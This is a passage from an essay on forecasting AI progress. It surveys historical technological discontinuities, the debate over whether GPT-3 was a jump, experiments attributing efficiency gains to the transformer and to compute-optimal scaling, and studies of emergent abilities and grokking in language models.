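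AI Impacts doubts that human ability forms such a sharp line, because people differ in skill and a machine's advantage differs from task to task. It also applies its argument about guns here. If people know that a threshold is valuable, they will spend money to reach it early, so the things people care about should change more smoothly than technical measures do. That is a fair reply to the examples of boats and jobs, but a weaker one to the example of the concealed AI, since nobody would be investing in that outcome. Yudkowsky also argues that the gap between ability and effect can work the other way, so that even a real leap in ability may have no visible effect on the economy. For example, if regulators and factories determine how soon a vaccine reaches patients, designing it in an hour instead of a day changes little.

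### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts set out to learn how easy it is to find large jumps and in what circumstances they arise. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt, many from a Facebook question, a Quora question, acquaintances and a public bounty (AI Impacts, 2019). They also searched Google Images for graphs with sudden bends. At the last count, they had yet to investigate about fifty of the suggestions.

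Because the researchers were looking for jumps, their sample contains more of them than a random one would. They therefore offer their figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends, not as an estimate. Even this bound is uncertain, because they studied some trends for only part of their history. They also don't count a discontinuity when a measure only returns to its trend, even if it stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once.

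AI Impacts now lists 38 trends (Grace's April 2020 update opens with 37 and ends with 38). Twenty had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data. Grace counted ten events that caused large jumps away from a clear trend:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Suspected cause or circumstance |
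|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a faster growth rate |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New technology replacing ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | One promoter's persistence |
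| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon of terror |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 for military loads | Threshold in range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, critical mass, vast spending |
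| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military loads across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold in range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | New class of materials |

The explanations in the last column are mostly Grace's guesses. She works out the transatlantic flight most fully. The Wright Flyer's top speed, about 30 miles an hour, was roughly the average speed of a record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and aeroplanes kept getting faster before any could fly that far. When two pilots crossed in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the ocean leapt even though speed and range had both improved step by step.

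The intercontinental missile is a similar case. Its rocket burns only at the start, so the missile has to reach around 7,000 knots to coast across an ocean. The aircraft that held the speed record flew at a few hundred knots, so any missile that could make the crossing would break the record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this. Smooth measures can hide abrupt consequences, but an observer who knows where the threshold lies can still forecast them.

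Both sides can cite the study's figures on frequency. A trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but 32% of the trends had at least one, and such jumps made up 14% of all progress on average. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. AI Impacts' page on AGI starts from an extremely low base rate, with "around five" verified examples, but the study's later count weakens that starting point.

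Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After YBa₂Cu₃O₇, for example, record superconducting temperatures rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a discontinuity should expect progress to be faster afterwards than it was before.

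The study offers only weak support for Christiano's idea that competition smooths progress. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while all the others averaged 0.7. The six measures closest to a product's purpose averaged only 0.3. We would expect this pattern if concentrated effort prevents jumps, but six trends are few, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions still to investigate. The study included two trends from AI, the one involving AlexNet and the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Chess strength rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out.

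### A less selective sample, and the choice of measure

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had earlier checked AI Impacts' work on ships, looked for a sample that nobody had selected for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read mainly their Wikipedia entries, and judged each one himself. He decided that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him a rate of 4 in 50, or 8%.

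Sempere warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. His list and AI Impacts' list share eight technologies, which allows a rough check. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, which is not far from his guess of a third. For AI he raised his estimate to about 30%, with GPT-3 as a possible reason, and admitted that he had no principled way to adjust it. A researcher from AI Impacts cautioned that a category as broad as robotics will probably contain a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare. AI is at least as broad, and a jump in one part of it may not matter.

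Critics of both projects say that a historian can reach any conclusion by choosing the measure and the time window. One complained that with enough archives and variables, even the Industrial Revolution looks continuous. The first transatlantic telegraph shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships needed over a week to cross. For a 140-character message, the measure AI Impacts chose, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend. But at that speed, any message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable brought no progress for long messages. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

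Sempere answered that he had found big jumps in a quarter of his list, so he had not made everything look smooth. This addresses the charge of bias towards continuity, but not the charge that the choice of measure decides the result. Choosing a measure before looking at the data would help, as would preferring one that people cared about at the time. One critic suggested asking whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown gradually for their builders and still come as a shock to Japan. Another critic thought trends were the wrong evidence, because a physicist in the 1930s could have learned far more about nuclear weapons from measurements of atomic masses than from the record of earlier explosives. He is surely right where people understand the mechanism that well, but for AI they mostly don't, and trends are often the best evidence they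 have.

### Was GPT-3 a jump?

In November 2021, readers of Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange argued about GPT-3, then the best-known language model. One participant had charted the best perplexity over time on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text that researchers have long used to compare language models. GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, which is far too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale.

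Another participant replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. On a related measure, bits per character, the participant roughly estimated that a model at 0.95 is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful. No one could tell from these scores why usefulness differs in this way, when a model would learn a task from a few examples or break into computers, or how much money the next small improvement would earn.

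Yudkowsky agreed, writing that people want to know when humans will land on the moon and can't predict that from a smooth trend in brain size. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know which abilities appear at which point on the curve, but nobody has.

Christiano said he would gladly extrapolate trends in measures other than perplexity, such as AI revenue, the jobs AI does, or scores on existing benchmarks, and he invited critics to propose better ones. The participant with the chart found it a little suspicious that the things said to jump were so often things nobody could measure. In Google's tests of a chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were had tracked perplexity almost linearly. Every new product goes from earning nothing to earning something, so GPT-3's first sales were weak evidence of a leap. Another participant accepted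 this, but pointed out that a forecaster would still need to know in advance what perplexity makes a model good enough to sell.

Each side is right about its own measure. GPT-3 was close to trend in predicting text, and no one in the discussion could point to a published forecast of what it would be able to do. The lack of forecasts counts against any claim that extrapolation had made GPT-3's abilities predictable, but it doesn't show that the abilities leapt. Showing that would require a record of how well earlier models did the same tasks. Many experts were surprised that the trend in perplexity continued, but people who extrapolate trends had the least reason to be. In another conversation from the same series (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky himself called GPT-3 "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's.

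### Jumps bought with money

GPT-3 may have been further ahead of earlier models in size than in perplexity. It was about ten times as large as the previous biggest language model, Microsoft's Turing NLG, which was only a few months old. Some participants in these debates argued that any jump in GPT-3's performance came from a jump in spending, since OpenAI had paid for a larger model and got what its scaling law predicted. A technical discontinuity would have been a better result from the same compute.

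The distinction matters for forecasting because spending is easier to predict than ideas. One participant estimated that a five-year crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest AI projects of the time. Training compute was then growing more than tenfold a year, so even this 10,000-fold leap would have put the programme slightly less than four years ahead. If compute had only doubled every year, the same leap would have put the programme more than 13 years ahead and would have counted as a moderate discontinuity.

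Others objected that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities also came from sudden investment. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and people still count nuclear weapons as a discontinuity. The reply was to count jumps from spending and jumps from technical advances, but separately. A rival with enough money can copy a jump in spending, and such jumps can't recur for long once budgets stop growing. A technical advance lets everyone who learns of it do more with the money they already have. The difference matters much less to the people a model could harm, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether its makers had a new idea or a bigger budget.

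## Experiments on how much each technical change contributed

To separate technical advances from spending, researchers usually measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 2 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a given loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 2. Researchers disagree about whether the total gain in language models came from many small changes or a few large ones.

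Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain from a technical change as a function of compute, since it can vary with scale. If the old method with compute *C* performs as well as the new method with compute *C* / *f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. Some changes have the same *f* at every amount of compute, so they save a student and a large company the same proportion of their compute. Others have an *f* that rises with *C*. Such a change might reduce the compute the student needs by a factor of 8 and the compute the company needs by a factor of several hundred, so the student's experiments would reveal little about its value to the company.

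### An estimate from published models

The best-known estimate treats the gain as independent of scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the test results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

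They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially with the calendar year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 14 halvings from 2014 to 2023, or around a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency.

Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Over the same years, the compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold. A separate calculation attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of introducing the factors. For example, scaling accounts for 81%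 of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and better methods account for 19%.

The fit can't show whether progress was smooth, because its equation assumes a smooth exponential. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. They then allowed the rate of progress to change once, and found a pronounced speed-up when they placed the change at the start of 2017 but only slight speed-ups when they placed it in other years. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

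A more serious objection is that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives the example of a company whose methods are so good that it can release the leading model without a huge dataset. If such cases are common, the fit understates how much of the improvement came from data and overstates how much came with the passage of time. The exponent for data, *β*, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce 22,000 to about 3.

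Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and is unsure even of the direction of the bias, since the companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. In his simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year came out as 16.5% or 93% depending on which pattern held. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects other estimates, with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses benchmark scores instead of loss, had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale. Experiments avoid the selection bias Whitfill describes, because the experimenter decides how much compute each method gets.

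### Removing components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered models could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of vectors) before each step | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
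| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes even doubled efficiency. The papers that first proposed such changes tended to report larger gains than later papers that tested them alongside other methods.

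The gains also overlapped. The team built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. The separate results predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older, recurrent LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. These two shortfalls are largely the same, because the 21.7 figure includes the same four changes.

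Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates what the modern engine contributed. That is plausible, but part of the shortfall may come from how they measured it. The 1.33 figure comes from lines fitted through many training runs. When they compared individual training curves instead, the four changes had a combined effect of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

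A total gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Even allowing for changes the team did not test, the small-scale gains came to less than 100.

### The transformer's advantage grows with scale

The team then trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of different sizes on the same web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each design they fitted a line of the form

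loss − 1.9 = *A* / *C*^*α*

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A higher exponent means that extra compute reduces the loss faster.

With these exponents, a modern transformer needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it grows as *C*^0.28, or by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute in use when the transformer appeared in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

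The retro and modern transformers, by contrast, improved at nearly the same rate, as did transformers trained with the older and newer rules for adjusting parameters. For these other changes, the gain measured on a small model is therefore roughly right for a large one.

Before this, many researchers thought that a network's design had little effect on its exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks. The two are built quite differently, but their losses fell with more training data at almost the same rate, with an exponent of 0.0656 give or take 1%. But both are recurrent, so transformers could still have a different exponent. In a 2021 study of speech models, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had already found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

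### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute *C*, a larger model means less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, with *N* growing as *C*^0.73 and *D* as *C*^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. With a hundred times the compute, the first rule gives a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, while the second gives about ten times as much of each.

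Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching away from the earlier rule, assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct. At 10¹⁹ operations, their equation gives a gain of about 1.0, so the choice of rule hardly matters. The gain is about 3.4 at 10²² and about 7.3 at 10²³. These figures are broadly in line with the gain of 2 to 4 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the frontier models of their time. The change required no new architecture, and it made almost no difference at the scale of many academic experiments.

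At the compute levels of 2023, replacing the LSTM with a transformer is worth a factor of 352 and the change of rule a factor of 3.7. The total gain from everything they included is 3,360. Because gains multiply, the share due to the two changes has to be calculated with logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 3.115 / 3.526 = 0.88

Efficiency doubled 11.7 times, and these two changes account for 10.3 of those doublings. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the 11.7 doublings. All the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The team's figure for these models, a twofold gain, comes from other papers.

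The 88% is a share of the gains the team counted, which exclude most improvements in data. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. If the 22,000 were right, the same two changes would account for 72% of it.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a company invents the transformer and then invents nothing more. Each year it trains the same design with more compute, and each increase doubles the design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM. The advantage is 8-fold in the first year, then 16-fold, 32-fold and 64-fold, so the company's methods seem to become twice as efficient every year. If the baseline is the company's first transformer instead, the gain is a factor of 1 every year, or no improvement, and this measurement is equally correct.

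Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier version of their estimates. They considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, the rate of frontier models. The gain over an LSTM grew by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stayed at a factor of 2. A researcher who plotted only the gain over the LSTM might attribute its growth to a steady supply of inventions, when most of it came from steady growth in compute.

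This complicates the argument over gradual progress. A smooth curve of efficiency over time is weak evidence that many small inventions produced it, because a single invention combined with steadily rising compute would produce a similar curve. The transformer was a discrete design change, but much of its benefit came over the following years as developers bought more compute, so it need not have caused a large jump when it appeared.

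If efficiency doubles every eight months, the transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels equals about four years of progress. Ho and colleagues used published models to estimate a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which they equated to nearly two years. Both figures fall well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. But the eight-month rate includes the transformer's own effect. If efficiency had grown only at the rate produced by the smaller changes between 2017 and 2023, a 77-fold gain would equal more than 25 years of progress. AI Impacts' method uses the rate before the invention, but there are too few published results from before 2017 to estimate that rate reliably.

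Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, considers what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. Using figures from the earlier version of the experiment, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels developers reached with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the smaller gain still comes from replacing the LSTM.

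Forethought also argues that the experiment may understate how much depends on scale. It cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the effect, but if either is roughly right, the largest of the supposedly constant gains also depends on scale.

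### From small models to the frontier

All the large numbers come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI, discussing the earlier version, notes that the largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the largest LSTM runs fewer than 10¹⁷, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Even the gain of 29 seems to rely on extrapolation, since an LSTM would need several times 10¹⁷ operations to fall that far behind, according to the published fits.

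Over such distances, small errors in slope produce large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their central estimate fell from 6,930 in the earlier version of the paper to 3,360 in the revised one. The share of the gain due to the two large changes is more stable. It was 89% in the earlier version, and the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the team tried.

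The comparison also depends on how good the LSTM was. The team used a single layer, which suits models of this size, and a two-layer version did worse at every scale they tested. A different design might still work better for much larger LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. These two biases would shift the measured gap in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

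In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of current language models determine their scaling exponents, and that changes to architecture or data alter only the coefficients, such as *A* in the formula above. That would explain why the retro and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate. It would also mean that most refinements of the transformer give a constant-factor gain. But the exponent they derive for large, well-trained models is 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the 0.093 measured for the small transformers. If the slope changes as models grow, a straight line fitted to small models will give the wrong gain for frontier models. Liu and Gore present their theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and it concerns transformers, so it doesn't settle how large LSTMs would behave.

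Small experiments can also miss a useful change. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted technical advances into those that depend on compute and those that don't. In its small-scale tests, the compute-dependent advances had no effect or made the model slightly worse, so a researcher who tested only small models would have discarded them.

### Data and later training

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, which is a poor way to detect the benefits of training on better text. Beren Millidge argues in the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from data, but sees signs that new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more.

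*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, tested this directly. The experimenters combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Better data alone raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and better model recipes alone raised it 3.7-fold. When both changed together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44.

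This agrees with the finding that refinements to the transformer have brought modest savings at small scale. It doesn't test the claim about LSTMs, because even its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, is a transformer. Its result for data may not hold at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may benefit more from a bigger, less selective collection. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* adds that many changes to models were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that compute-equivalent gains from small runs don't measure.

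No experiment described here covers the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training improved the first reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but it falls outside the period they studied. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before rewards can reinforce what it did, though it knows of no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI observed that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent inventions can't easily explain that, because their gains grow only when compute does, and Epoch considers better data the likelier cause.

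## Whether larger models gain abilities suddenly

Compute-equivalent gains measure how much less compute a model needs to reach a given loss, but not what the model can do at that loss. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute grows, scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

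On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also worked only in larger models. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps helped only from about 10²³ operations, and one form of instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse.

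### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

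| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily as accuracy per token rises, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the effect worse. With 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per token will more likely than not get every one wrong, so it seems to lack an ability it has to a slight degree. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but their formula produces curves much like the published ones.

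"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers earned credit, performance on the longer answers leapt. When answers were scored by how many digits needed changing, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. But the test covered only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the data could hide a fairly sharp change between those two.

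Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. A model that gives the right option a probability of 26% and a wrong one 27% scores 0, and moving two percentage points from the wrong option to the right one raises the score to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that exact-match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used these two kinds of scoring, because if most did, most claims of emergence would involve them anyway.

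Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores stayed flat. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The point about multiple-choice thresholds partly answers this argument. But Schaeffer went further than his evidence when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

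### When only the whole answer is useful

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For someone who needs ten correct tokens, the rise from 11% to 60% in fully correct answers is a real change, even though accuracy per token rises only from 80% to 95%.

Longer answers make the rise steeper. For a hundred-token answer, the chance of getting every token right is 0.6% at 95% accuracy per token, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. A developer who measures accuracy per token can anticipate the rise, but users usually can't because they see only finished answers.

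A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but improves continuously under a finer one. The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues' definition requires only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues deny that a model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík uses the word in a third sense. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that a network's abilities belong to the whole system and can't be derived from the behaviour of its individual neurons. An ability could be emergent in this sense even if it took years to develop.

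### What stays abrupt under graded scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain even when answers receive partial credit, so scoring does not explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same architecture. They then compared the models' results on 12 tasks with their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small models with a lot of training or large models with less.

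On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in two languages), all models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. On the two exams, the probability that the models assigned to the correct option also began to rise at about that loss, even though this measure has no threshold.

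Their other graded measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. It improved even above the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that this doesn't always mean the model is better at the task. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it instead gives all four options equal probability, the score improves to 0.75, though the model is no better at identifying the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to argue that jumps in LaMDA's results disappear under graded scoring, so some of the smooth improvement they saw may have been of this kind.

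After the threshold, scores on the four tasks climbed gradually. In the terms used for progress over time, this is a change of rate, which doesn't require a jump. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and tokens.

### Differences between identical training runs

Most graphs in this debate show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits.

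At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, more models fell into the successful group, so the average score rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped from low to high. On a second task, counting, performance leapt abruptly with size for some random seeds and rose in a nearly straight line for others.

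The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues graded each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, so the scoring had not created them. The team did find a real threshold in size. No model with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums, but most models succeeded only at a size well above that. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have put the threshold too high.

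Repeating a large training run 80 times would cost too much, so the team started from existing language models, the Qwen2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the models' last layers to 80 different sets of random values and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the versions with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the versions already did so at 10%.

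The half-billion-parameter versions also split into groups when measured by their loss on the exam answers, while their pretraining loss had a distribution with a single smooth peak. The groups differed mostly in whether a version had learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, a much smaller skill than knowing law or physics. Nobody has published such a test on complete training runs of frontier models.

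### Predicting abilities before they appear

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula can predict exact answers from accuracy per token if small models already get some tokens right. Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. If a graded score is also flat, as on the exams Du and colleagues studied, there is no trend to extend. Wei and colleagues analyzed loss on the correct answers but could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

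In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained models directly on the task being tested. According to Zhao and colleagues, some abilities then appeared in smaller models than usual. This suggests that the smaller models had the capacity for the task but had been trained on too few examples of it in ordinary text. Developers could use such training on small models to get early warning of abilities that larger models may gain without it.

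A prediction that an ability will not appear with more compute, based on flat scores so far, can also be wrong. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the practice of predicting text in one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later scored above chance without such a change.

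Size alone does not reliably predict a language model's abilities. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible causes. Instruction tuning first seemed to require a model with about 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work with 11 billion. A forecast that ties an ability to a number of parameters can therefore be out of date within months.

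### Abrupt change within a single training run

Other experiments follow a single model as it trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for instance, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. That modulus gives 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the model on half of these pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.

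The model first memorised the training pairs but did only about as well as random guessing on unseen pairs. Long after it got every training pair right, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this grokking. Only the amount of training had changed, not the size of the model or its data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeated the experiment and found the same delay, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) lists reports of grokking in other problems, including image classification. But *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) found little else about grokking that was consistent across studies.

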